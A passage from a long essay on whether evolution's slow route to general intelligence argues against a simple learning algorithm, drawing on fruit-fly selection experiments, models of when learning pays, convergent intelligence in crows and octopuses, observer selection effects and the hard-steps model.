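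Prior experience clearly explains part of the gap in driving, but not all of it, because Patel had already counted the 16 years. And no one has built a general learner that could spend 16 simulated years watching, reading and playing and then learn to drive in 20 hours. If most of a teenager's useful knowledge comes from childhood and not from the genome, we still have to explain how a child learned so much from so little experience. This is the best version of Sutskever's argument, and it doesn't depend on driving being a recent skill.

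Patel also replies that models need far more examples than people do, even after pretraining. He writes that a trained model needs a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while an educated person does not. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and mark answers, and in one common method the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Patel offers no controlled measurement of this, and spending is a poor substitute for one. Companies want a model to be reliable for millions of customers, which may take far more examples than basic competence does. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also lists like-for-like comparisons in which networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people or animals. In one, a language model learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. In another, a general-purpose network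 needed no more visual data than chicks raised in virtual reality. The chick result is a problem for the second step of Sutskever's argument, because vision is where an evolved prior should help most.

Whether the translation example shows learning depends on what counts as learning. The book is in the model's input while it answers, and none of the model's connections change, so it retains nothing after the session ends, whereas a person who studies the book remembers some of it the following year. Patel may be right that models are inefficient at lasting learning, even if they are quick to use what they have just read. To settle this, researchers would have to teach educated people and pretrained models the same unfamiliar skill from the same material, then test both later without the material.

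### What "better machine learning" could be

Even if such a test favoured people, the reason might not be a better learning rule. Sutskever contrasts a complicated prior with a better way of learning, but his own account of driving includes a simple prior, which falls between the two. He says teenagers improve without a teacher because they have a robust value function, an inner sense of how well they are doing. He also suggests that emotions shape this sense and that evolution hard-coded them. His evidence is a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever told Patel that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are fairly simple. A simple innate prior of this kind could help with algebra as much as with finding food.

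The brain may still use a better learning rule than backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each connection in a neural network should change. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons might follow, and that none has clearly beaten backpropagation. The essay also raises the question of why the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain if human learning is so special. If people do have a superior learning rule, they probably share it with other apes. Mathematics would then be a recent product of a very old mechanism, and its short history would not show how long that mechanism took to evolve.

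None of this limits what models can do. Patel points out that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it pays for the training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. AI has now proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, the field Sutskever used as evidence that people learn better than models. Those proofs are compatible with his claim, since the models had read far more mathematics than any person could in a lifetime.

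## Fruit flies bred to learn and the effect of ancestral environments

Good learners may have evolved late because they were hard for selection to produce, or because the benefits of better learning seldom outweighed its drawbacks. The dates fit either explanation. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* contrasts these as genetic and ecological explanations. If the genetic explanation is right, a population that would benefit greatly from better learning will fail to improve, because the useful variants hardly ever occur. If the ecological one is right, the population should improve quickly once conditions change to favor better learning. Biologists can test this on fruit flies, which produce a new generation every two weeks.

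### Breeding faster learners

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the method. From a stock of flies caught in Basel, the researchers set up eight experimental populations and eight controls, with 150 adults in each generation. The flies spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes to lay eggs on, one of orange jelly and one of pineapple. For the first three hours only, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter.

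A fly that remembered for several hours which fruit had been bitter left more offspring. An inborn liking for one fruit didn't help in the long run, because the bitter fruit alternated between generations. The control flies lived in the same way but never tasted quinine.

At the start, the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From generation 15, about seven months into the experiment, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls. Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning would have given them a 15 per cent reproductive advantage over the controls under the same rules. The published results cover 51 generations, but most of the improvement came in the first 20.

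The control flies also learned, but more slowly. A single 45-minute session with bitter fruit changed where the experimental flies laid their eggs, while the controls needed three to five sessions. After seven sessions, the two groups did equally well. The experimental flies also remembered for longer, still avoiding the formerly bitter fruit three hours after training, whereas the controls showed no detectable effect after two hours.

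Selection on one narrow task, with oranges and pineapples, had improved a broader ability to learn from unpleasant events. The experimental flies also did better with apple and tomato, and in a very different test that Kawecki describes. Experimenters put about 50 flies in a tube, let in an odour and shook the tube violently, then let in a second odour without shaking. Afterwards the flies could move towards either odour. The experimental flies were better at avoiding the one that had come with the shaking, and after repeated training they still remembered it better a day later.

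Other experiments suggest that this result was not luck. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that within ten generations, *Nasonia*, a small parasitic wasp, became better at learning to associate a colour with a host. Kawecki also mentions male flies that became better at recognising unreceptive females after 21 generations. But he reports that an attempt to breed flies directly for success in the shaking test failed.

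### What better learning costs

Flies can improve this quickly, yet wild flies haven't already done so, probably because the faster learners were worse at other things.

Mery tested how well the flies' larvae competed for food. He put ten eggs from an experimental or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and later counted the red-eyed and white-eyed adults. With plenty of yeast to eat, the experimental and control larvae did equally well. Kawecki reports that when food was very scarce, control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but the faster learners only about 55 per cent. Crossing the experimental populations with one another did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause.

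For every white-eyed fly that survived, four control flies did, but only 1.2 faster learners. If the same ratio held in direct competition, the controls would outnumber the learners by more than three to one, far outweighing a 15 per cent gain from choosing better places to lay eggs. Mery's flies could still evolve to learn better because he raised their larvae with plenty of food.

The faster learners also aged sooner. Females' lives were 15 per cent shorter than those of controls, and males' were 10 per cent shorter, though wild flies rarely live long enough for this to matter much. The trade-off also appears in reverse. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. Flies bred to survive on poor food as larvae also became worse learners. These reverse experiments make it less likely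 that the drawbacks of better learning came from genes that spread by chance in Mery's cages. Researchers have not yet identified the mechanism. The trade-off does not extend to every trait, since better learners resist parasites just as well as other flies do.

All these disadvantages come with the ability to learn, whether or not a fly ever uses it. Using it has further disadvantages. Flies that Mery gave a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies kept in similar conditions with nothing to learn. Learners also do badly until they have learned, as Zador's example illustrated. Young birds starve, for instance, because they are not yet good at finding food.

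### When learning pays

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that the timing of environmental change affects whether learning's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. As *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises his argument, learning has the advantage when conditions change between generations but stay regular within each one. Earlier theorists had mostly said that changing environments favour learning.

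An example with invented numbers shows why. An animal eats ten meals in its life, and each time it chooses between an orange and a pineapple. One is good and worth one point, and the other is worth nothing. An animal with a fixed instinct always chooses the orange. A learner guesses at its first meal, finds out which fruit was good, and from then on chooses whichever was good last time. The learner's brain takes one point off its lifetime total.

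| Environment | Fixed instinct | Learner | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orange is always good | 10 | 8.5 | instinct |
| The good fruit varies between generations but stays the same for life | 5 on average | 8.5 | learning |
| The good fruit changes at random from meal to meal | 5 | 4 | ignoring experience |
| The orange is good at a random 80 per cent of meals, in every generation | 8 | 5.6 | instinct |

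The learner outscores an animal with a fixed instinct only where the situation changes between generations but holds steady within each one. Its advantage there is larger than the average scores suggest, because the animal with a fixed instinct scores ten in some generations and zero in others, and a family line that scores zero even once dies out. In the last environment, a cleverer learner could keep a tally and discover that oranges are usually good, but even with a perfect tally it could not beat an animal born preferring them.

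Lifespan also matters. If the good fruit changes from one generation to the next, an animal that eats n meals gains an average of n/2 points from instinct and n − 1.5 from learning. Learning is therefore better only for animals that live to eat more than three meals. If the brain used up four points instead of one, they would have to eat more than nine. Short lives and brains that use up more points both favour instinct, even if a better learner could easily evolve.

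Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this reasoning in fruit flies with an experiment based on Mery and Kawecki's method. As Hollis and Guillette explain in *Associative Learning in Insects*, Dunlap and Stephens's model compares how reliably experience predicts the right choice with how reliably a single fixed choice turns out to be right. Learning should evolve only when the first exceeds the second. Suppose bitterness correctly identifies the worse fruit 75 per cent of the time. If oranges are better in half of all generations, a fly should learn, but if they are better in 90 per cent of generations, it should ignore what it tastes and lay its eggs on oranges.

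*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap's doctoral thesis (published as Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that 30 generations of selection confirmed this. The combination of the two probabilities determined whether a population evolved to learn or not to learn. So the same species can gain or lose learning ability depending on the statistics of its environment. An ancient lineage may have learned poorly because instinct was usually right where it lived.

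*The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) reports a result that fits the model less well. The same fruit was the right one in every generation, which ought to favour instinct, but learning improved anyway. A probable reason is that the flies' instinct was imperfect, unlike the instinct in the table. At the start of the experiment, untrained flies laid only about 57 per cent of their eggs on orange when it was the right place for all of them, so there was still plenty of error for learning to reduce. Even a constant environment can favour learning until evolution has perfected the instinct.

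Learning can also either slow or speed up the evolution of the instinct that would replace it. When orange was the right fruit, flies that could learn evolved an inborn preference for it more slowly than flies given no chance to learn, but when pineapple was right, they evolved one faster. Kawecki tentatively suggests that most flies already preferred orange, and a little learning led even those with a weaker preference to choose well, so selection favoured a strong preference less. With pineapple, the flies least biased against it would have been the most likely to try it and learn that it was good, which would have increased their advantage over the rest.

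### A readiness to learn some things

Animals learn some associations far more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that rats readily learn to avoid a sweet taste followed by illness, but not one followed by an electric shock to the feet. Psychologists call this prepared learning. It is an innate prior in the learning process itself, since the rat does not avoid the taste until it has been ill.

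Dunlap and Stephens showed in 2014 that selection can produce such a readiness in the laboratory. They kept flies in artificial environments where either odours or colours were the more reliable guide to where to lay eggs. According to Dunlap's thesis, after 40 generations each population learned better about the cue that had been more reliable in its environment. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news site (UMSL, 2014) that the key was "the statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence."

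Such a preference need not involve a new learning mechanism. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats such differences as adjustments to one associative mechanism, such as how much a single experience strengthens a particular connection. For example, a fly can use the same learning rule for odour and colour but change its connections from odour more quickly. Forty generations are enough to change settings like these, so hundreds of millions of years are ample time for the priors that distinguish species to evolve.

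### Specialised modules or general mechanisms

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that selection can build a complex mental mechanism only for problems that recur over many generations, such as recognising a face or choosing a mate. They therefore expect the human mind to consist mainly of specialised modules, each suited to one kind of problem. Because "jacks of all trades are masters of none," they also expect a module to solve its own kind of problem better than a general mechanism would.

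Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept modules for stable problems, such as finding one's way in three-dimensional space. But they argue that human ancestors also faced much that was new. European pollen records show forest and cold steppe replacing each other repeatedly over the past million years, with some shifts taking decades and some conditions lasting centuries. On their account, these unpredictable changes favoured general intelligence and general learning, which can handle problems no ancestor had met.

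Tooby and Cosmides object that a purely general problem-solver would have no way to choose which problems to solve, since at any moment it could do countless different things. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that evolved motives make this choice. Hunger gives a child a goal and a way to tell whether it has been met, but the child may get food by crying, copying someone or making a plan. This reply seems sufficient, and it is close to Byrnes's division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that supplies its goals.

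Their examples of general problem-solving include ravens. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach it, a raven had to pull up a length of string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and some birds managed it soon after first seeing the string. It seems unlikely that ravens evolved a module specifically for retrieving food hung on strings.

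Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, finds a contradiction in the claim that intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. Novel problems have by definition not occurred before, so selection cannot have shaped anything to fit them. He proposes that problems which differ on the surface share abstract features. Things that look alike tend to behave alike, some events reliably go together, and causes come before effects. These relations have held in every generation, and a mind that evolved to use them can solve problems that are new in every other respect.

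For Mery's flies, the right fruit changed every generation, so selection could not build in a preference for one fruit. But in every generation, the fruit that had been bitter remained the wrong choice later. Selection acted on the flies' ability to use that relation, and the same ability also helped them in tests with tomatoes and shaken tubes.

Koenigshofer calls this kind of ability a specialisation, whereas Chiappe and MacDonald would call it general. They disagree partly over the word "general", since a mechanism that can detect which events go together in any domain is general for most purposes. Tooby and Cosmides are right that selection needs recurrence, but that doesn't imply that selection can produce only narrow modules. Their point about efficiency is stronger, because the table also shows that a specialised instinct beats a learner where a problem never changes.

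The changing climate is less convincing as an explanation of human generality in particular. Stephens's rule requires conditions that change over a century and stay fairly steady within a lifetime. But other mammals lived through the same changes, and most did not evolve anything like human intelligence. The climate may have made learning more valuable for all of them, but not enough to outweigh its drawbacks for most. Human ancestors also created fast-changing conditions for themselves, including languages that differ between generations and places but stay steady while a child learns them.

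### Generality from a large set of tools

The economist Robin Hanson proposed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that surplus parts can be another source of generality. His first example is single-celled organisms, some of which can live on a wide range of foods. They do this by making many more enzymes than they need at any one time, rather than by using a single general method of digestion, and different combinations of these enzymes can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Making the surplus takes a lot of resources, but it makes improvement easier, because a random change is less likely to ruin something essential. Hanson's similar example from electronics is that circuits with four times as many logic gates as they needed could evolve new functions easily, while circuits with no spare gates could not.

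Hanson suggests that human brains became general in the same way, by accumulating a very large set of mental tools that can be connected in many combinations. A simple search finds combinations that work, partly through evolution and partly through each brain's learning. He thinks the number of tools matters more than any one of them. Eventually human ancestors had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy each other reliably, and much of the search then happened through culture.

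If Hanson is right, there may be no simple algorithm for general intelligence, because even with a short search procedure, the tools would take a long time to describe. His account also explains why generality came late, since a large collection of tools takes a long time to assemble even if no single step is difficult.

But his evidence fits the alternative about as well. He points out that people can often recover abilities after brain damage, and that a smaller volume of the brain becomes active as someone gets better at a task. A brain that learned most of its tools with one rule could do both. Artificial networks also develop a variety of useful parts during training, such as detectors for edges and textures, although their designers supplied none of them. The dispute is about how many of the tools are inherited. The genome has room for many, but Hanson does not list them or estimate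 how much of it they would take up.

### Large brains and long childhoods

Whatever makes human minds general has large biological drawbacks. Kawecki notes that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and in infants as much as half. A baby's large head makes birth dangerous for mother and child. Chiappe and MacDonald add that larger brains tend to go with demanding parental care, late sexual maturity and a long juvenile period.

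The delay alone can rule out better learning for many animals. Suppose a mutation greatly improves learning but postpones breeding by five years. If 20 per cent of the young die each year, only a third of those that would have bred at the old age survive to breed at the new one. In a population of steady size, the survivors must then have three times as many offspring to compensate. If only 5 per cent die each year, they need about 30 per cent more. These figures are invented, but they show that the same improvement can be harmful for a heavily hunted animal and beneficial for one that lives in safety.

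General learning is an advantage where the environment changes at the right rate, adults live long, and parents can feed and protect their young while they learn. Few animals meet all three conditions, so selection for general learning was probably weak in most lineages most of the time. As calculated earlier, when selection is weak, a late arrival is almost no evidence against a simple algorithm.

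### How far flies can bear on people

Mery's flies improved too quickly to have relied on new mutations. By the formula used earlier, even a new mutation with a 15 per cent advantage would take about 67 generations to spread through 150 flies, but the difference was clear after 15 generations. Selection must have combined variants that the wild population already carried, so the experiment cannot show how long evolution took to produce them.

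The flies also gained no new kind of learning. With enough training, the controls reached the same level, so the selected flies had evolved only faster learning and better memory. The experiments are good evidence that ecology, not genetics, limits how well flies learn simple associations. They are much weaker evidence that flies could evolve general reasoning if their environment rewarded it. A fruit fly has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a person, and nobody has selected flies on problems as varied as the ones people solve. The populations that Dunlap's laboratory had evolved died out when it closed during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, so any new tests will have to begin with new flies. Simulated evolution is a more practical way to study generality, because the programmer can make the training tasks as varied as they like.

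Hollis and Guillette doubt that learning had a separate origin, and conclude that associative learning comes with any nervous system. They note that insects from a wide range of families can learn associations, including antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and seemed to have little need to learn. If so, models such as Dunlap and Stephens's explain when selection suppresses learning, not how it began. Hollis and Guillette also suggest that the known disadvantages of learning come from skills more complex than simple association. That is harder to reconcile with Mery's flies, which became better at simple associations but worse in other ways.

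Nobody has studied learning in several orders of insects, including mayflies and termites, so the claim that every nervous system can learn is still partly a prediction. If it is correct, the simplest learning is as old as neurons, so the argument from lateness would apply only to the abilities that larger-brained animals added to association. The fly experiments did not select for any of those abilities.

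## Independent evolution of intelligence and the bias of being an observer

Our own ancestry is a biased sample for judging how hard it was to evolve the abilities that flies lack. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. If intelligence evolved on only one in a trillion planets with life, people there would still look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, as we do. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect.

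Shulman and Bostrom show how serious the bias could be with two scenarios. In the first, algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, and most planets with life eventually produce minds like ours. In the second, these algorithms are rare, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such minds. The visible universe has only about 10²¹ stars, so the second scenario needs a vastly larger universe to produce minds like ours. But if the universe is that large, every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced it.

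### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for one scenario over the other. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

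Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

| | Before you learn the room number | After you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | even odds | heads, 100 to 1 |
| With self-indication | tails, 100 to 1 | even odds |

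With self-sampling alone, a low room number favours heads, because everyone in the heads world has a low number but only 1 per cent of people in the tails world do. With self-indication, you start out favouring tails because it creates 100 times as many people, and a low room number cancels that advantage.

The same reasoning applies to planets. With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, since all observers in both scenarios evolved. But we can still learn from features of our planet that observers could have evolved without. Suppose echolocation exists either on all planets with observers or on 1 per cent of them. Finding echolocation in bats then favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1.

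Self-indication overwhelmingly favors the easy scenario. Someone who began at even odds would conclude that it is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, and even evidence favoring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. This is a very strong conclusion to reach without any fossil evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

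Even the self-indication assumption does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Under this assumption, we count only observers in our situation, who live on an old planet and see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that situation. But the assumption still nearly rules out the view that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, so the biological evidence matters mainly to people who reason by self-sampling alone.

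### Minds outside the human line

Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they could exist without any other intelligent species. Animals that evolved intelligence separately from us are therefore much better evidence than our own ancestors of how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom give three examples of such animals.

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | What they can do |
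|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | remember, communicate visually, use tools |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | make tools, deceive rivals to protect stored food |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | use tools, judge number, recognise themselves in mirrors |

Newer estimates of when mammals and reptiles split make the ancestor we share with crows slightly older. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles.

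An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose a thousand separate lineages each had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving abilities like these. The probability that at least three would succeed is about one in six billion. Evolving the mind of a crow from a simple nervous system therefore can't require that much luck in each lineage separately.

The evolution of intelligence could still depend on luck that the lineages shared. All three inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. They may also have inherited less obvious traits, as happened with eyes. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. Shared luck could also include later events, such as the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs and changed the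 prospects of both mammals and birds.

The inherited part matters most for the dispute over simple algorithms. If associative learning comes with any nervous system, as Hollis and Guillette think, the worm-like ancestor probably already had a learning rule. The lineages leading to octopuses, crows and elephants may then have expanded and adapted that rule instead of each evolving a new one. Their success would show that evolution can readily build capable brains around an existing rule, but not how hard it was for the rule to evolve.

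Another limitation is that these animals' brains may not scale up to human ability. A chess program can beat any human player, but its methods do not easily extend to other tasks. Similarly, an octopus's methods might work well for hunting crabs but be a poor basis for mathematics. No other living species has reached human-level ability, so convergence provides little evidence about the remaining gap between a crow's or an ape's mind and ours.

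The lack of a second human-like species is also only weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards human-level intelligence was hard. People have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach that niche usually keeps others out, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where such intelligence evolves easily.

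### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, is the best place to look for one computation that evolved twice. In mammals it includes the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. In birds its neurons form clusters instead, but some of its functions are similar. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes a visual pathway in the bird pallium in which one region responds to colour and the angle of lines, and a later region recognises objects and learns categories. Biologists consider the earlier region functionally comparable to some visual areas of the mammalian cortex.

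Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 examined how such similarities arose. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) recorded when neurons form in chick, gecko and mouse embryos and which genes are active in them. The sensory circuits of the three species have equivalent structures and functions, but the corresponding neurons form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares this to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but grow in very different ways.

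*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share with mammals most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. The excitatory neurons, which activate others, are also similar around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but have diverged in the rest of the pallium. The third paper listed in *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) compared cell types by their enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when and where genes are active, and found similarities between mammals and birds.

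Together, the papers are good evidence that similar circuits can arise along different developmental routes, but they do not show that evolution found the same learning algorithm twice. BCAM, a mathematics institute that took part in the study of chicks, geckos and mice, reports from its mathematical modelling that bird and mammal circuits evolved towards similar patterns of activity over time. But two networks can have similar activity and still change their connections by different rules. The inhibitory neurons and much of the hippocampal region also seem to be inherited from a common ancestor. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* adds that biologists still dispute which parts of the pallium correspond across vertebrate groups.

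Circuits that chicks, geckos and mice have in common cannot explain why some birds, such as crows, are exceptionally clever. These circuits may be similar because seeing and hearing place much the same demands on a gecko as on a mouse.

Grillo's comparison suggests how a simple principle could still be involved. Bird and bat wings both produce lift by pushing air downwards. That principle is short, although the instructions for growing a wing are long and differ between the two animals. A short learning rule could likewise operate in brains with very different anatomy. The 2025 papers make this more plausible by showing that brains can do similar work without the layered neocortex, but they did not measure such a rule.

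### Picking locks against a deadline

Convergence can't show how likely a step was if it happened only once, so researchers have tried to infer this from when such steps occurred. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, roughly as long as the Earth can support life, although evolution and the ageing of the Sun seem to have little to do with each other. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and it tends to appear late on the few that do. Carter therefore concluded that intelligent life is rare.

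On this account, evolution had to pass one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) explains their timing with a thief who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The thief doesn't remember which combinations have failed, so the chance of success never improves. The table compares the usual time to open each lock with the time it takes in the rare hours when all five open.

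| Lock | Usual average time | Average time in successful hours |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| Two dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 hours |

The five-dial lock usually takes ten times as long to open as the four-dial lock, but in successful hours both take the same time on average. Suppose the five-dial lock is the only one. Its chance of opening is about 1 in 6,000 in every minute of the hour, so if it opens within the hour, it is about equally likely to have opened at any minute, and the average time is half an hour. A lock that usually takes a million hours would open far less often, but its average in successful hours would also be half an hour. With several hard locks, the opening times divide the hour at random points,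 and each interval has the same average length, including the time left after the last lock opens.

Harder locks make the thief succeed less often, but they don't make the successful attempts take longer. With a 10-hour lock and a 100-hour lock, the thief succeeds in about one in 2,000 one-hour attempts. If the second lock took a million hours, the thief would succeed once in 20 million attempts, but each lock would still take a third of an hour on average in the successful ones.

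Brooks assumed that the hardest problems take evolution the longest, which is true of easy steps, like the first two locks, but false of hard ones. If a step in the evolution of learning took 500 million years on Earth, its expected time without a deadline could have been ten billion years or ten trillion. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) conclude from a statistical model that the expected times for Earth's major transitions probably exceed the planet's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Their high estimates depend heavily on the model's starting point, which assumes almost nothing about how difficult the transitions were, because timing can't distinguish hard steps from extremely hard ones.

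### Counting the hard steps

Although timing reveals little about the difficulty of each hard step, it does limit how many there were. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step m out of n as

m × t_h / (n + 1)

where t_h is the total time the planet stays habitable. Carter first took t_h to be ten billion years, the expected life of the Sun, which fits a single hard step. Newer models suggest the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, for a total of five or six billion. This fits three to six steps, and Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) revised the count upwards.

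Humans seem to have appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If evolution needed n hard steps, and all of them happened before the habitable period ended, the chance that they were finished this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, 1 per cent for 20 and about one in five billion for 100. It is therefore very unlikely that evolution needed hundreds of hard steps, however difficult each one was.

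Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to argue that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If there were five hard steps and the last one has just happened, the other four are equally likely to have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the last six million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5 per cent. The model allows for one recent hard step because observers should appear soon after the last one.

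The limit is much weaker over longer periods. The same calculation gives a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the other four steps happened in the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses. For that period, clever animals outside the human line are better evidence than the dates.

The result depends on the steps happening in order, each with a constant chance per year once the previous one is complete, and on extinction not undoing any of them. It also depends on the habitable period ending when expected. If some disaster would otherwise have ended it 100 million years from now, about 45 hard steps would fit the timing, and the chance of a second one since the chimpanzee split would rise to about 6 per cent.

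Dead ends are a more serious problem. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that when a faster change can permanently block a critical step, the step may happen quickly if it happens at all. Suppose a lineage of early toolmaking apes usually settles within a million years into a way of life that blocks further progress, while the step towards human intelligence would take a billion years on average. Only about one such lineage in a thousand would take that step, but those that did would take about a million years on average. Several of these unlikely steps could fit into the time since the split. The limit of one therefore applies only if a lineage that has not yet taken a step can still take it later.

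Even where the limit holds, it applies only to hard steps. Under the model, human intelligence is unlikely to have needed a series of separate improbable steps after the split, but it could have needed any number of easy ones.

### Whether the environment set the pace

In February 2025, Mills, Macalady and colleagues argued in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each may have been fairly likely once the environment allowed it.

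Oxygen is their main example. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the oxygen in today's air. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after more than 90 per cent of Earth's history so far. If people could not have lived much earlier, no improbable step is needed to explain our late arrival.

Mills and colleagues also offer three reasons why a likely step might appear to have happened only once. The first lineage to take it may have filled the niche and kept others out. It may have changed the environment so much that no other lineage could follow, as the first oxygen producers changed the air. Or other lineages may have taken the same step and left no trace. For example, plants and algae inherited their ability to use sunlight from an ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium, and biologists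 long thought this merger was unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* underwent a similar merger about 100 million years ago, and only three species that carry the result are known today. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second merger.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each known transition might have waited for the right conditions, but objects that this does not explain why the transitions are spaced fairly evenly, or why the typical gap is close to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both. But the even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers have used it to choose candidate steps. Watson, for instance, rules out several proposed steps partly because they happened too close together.

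Hanson also notes that we see no civilisation that has spread through space. If none of the steps leading to the present is improbable, something else must explain this absence. But an improbable step could lie anywhere on the path to such a civilisation, including in our future, so the absence is not evidence about brains specifically.

Watson accepts that environmental change takes time and adds it to the model. If Δ is the total delay during which no further hard step was possible, the average time of the last step becomes

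(n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1)

If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and the delays are 1.5 billion, the number of steps that best fits our arrival falls from four to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes humans because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

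Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative is less developed than that model in explaining the evolution of brains. Low oxygen can't explain the 400 million years that passed after the air became breathable for people, which is about two thirds of the history of nervous systems. Other conditions may have mattered, or most animals may have lived in ways that made better learning of little benefit, as the fly experiments suggest. A long series of easy steps could also have taken that long.

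Telescopes may help settle part of the dispute. Watson expects almost no other planets to have atmospheres rich in oxygen from photosynthesis, whereas Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. But finding such an atmosphere would show only that photosynthesis was not a hard step, because the later evolution of brains could still have needed luck.

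### What rare intelligence would imply about learning

If intelligence is rare because photosynthesis or complex cells rarely evolve, its rarity does not affect how plausible a simple learning algorithm is. If Mills and colleagues are right that large brains could not have worked under earlier conditions, the late arrival of intelligence is not evidence against a simple algorithm either.

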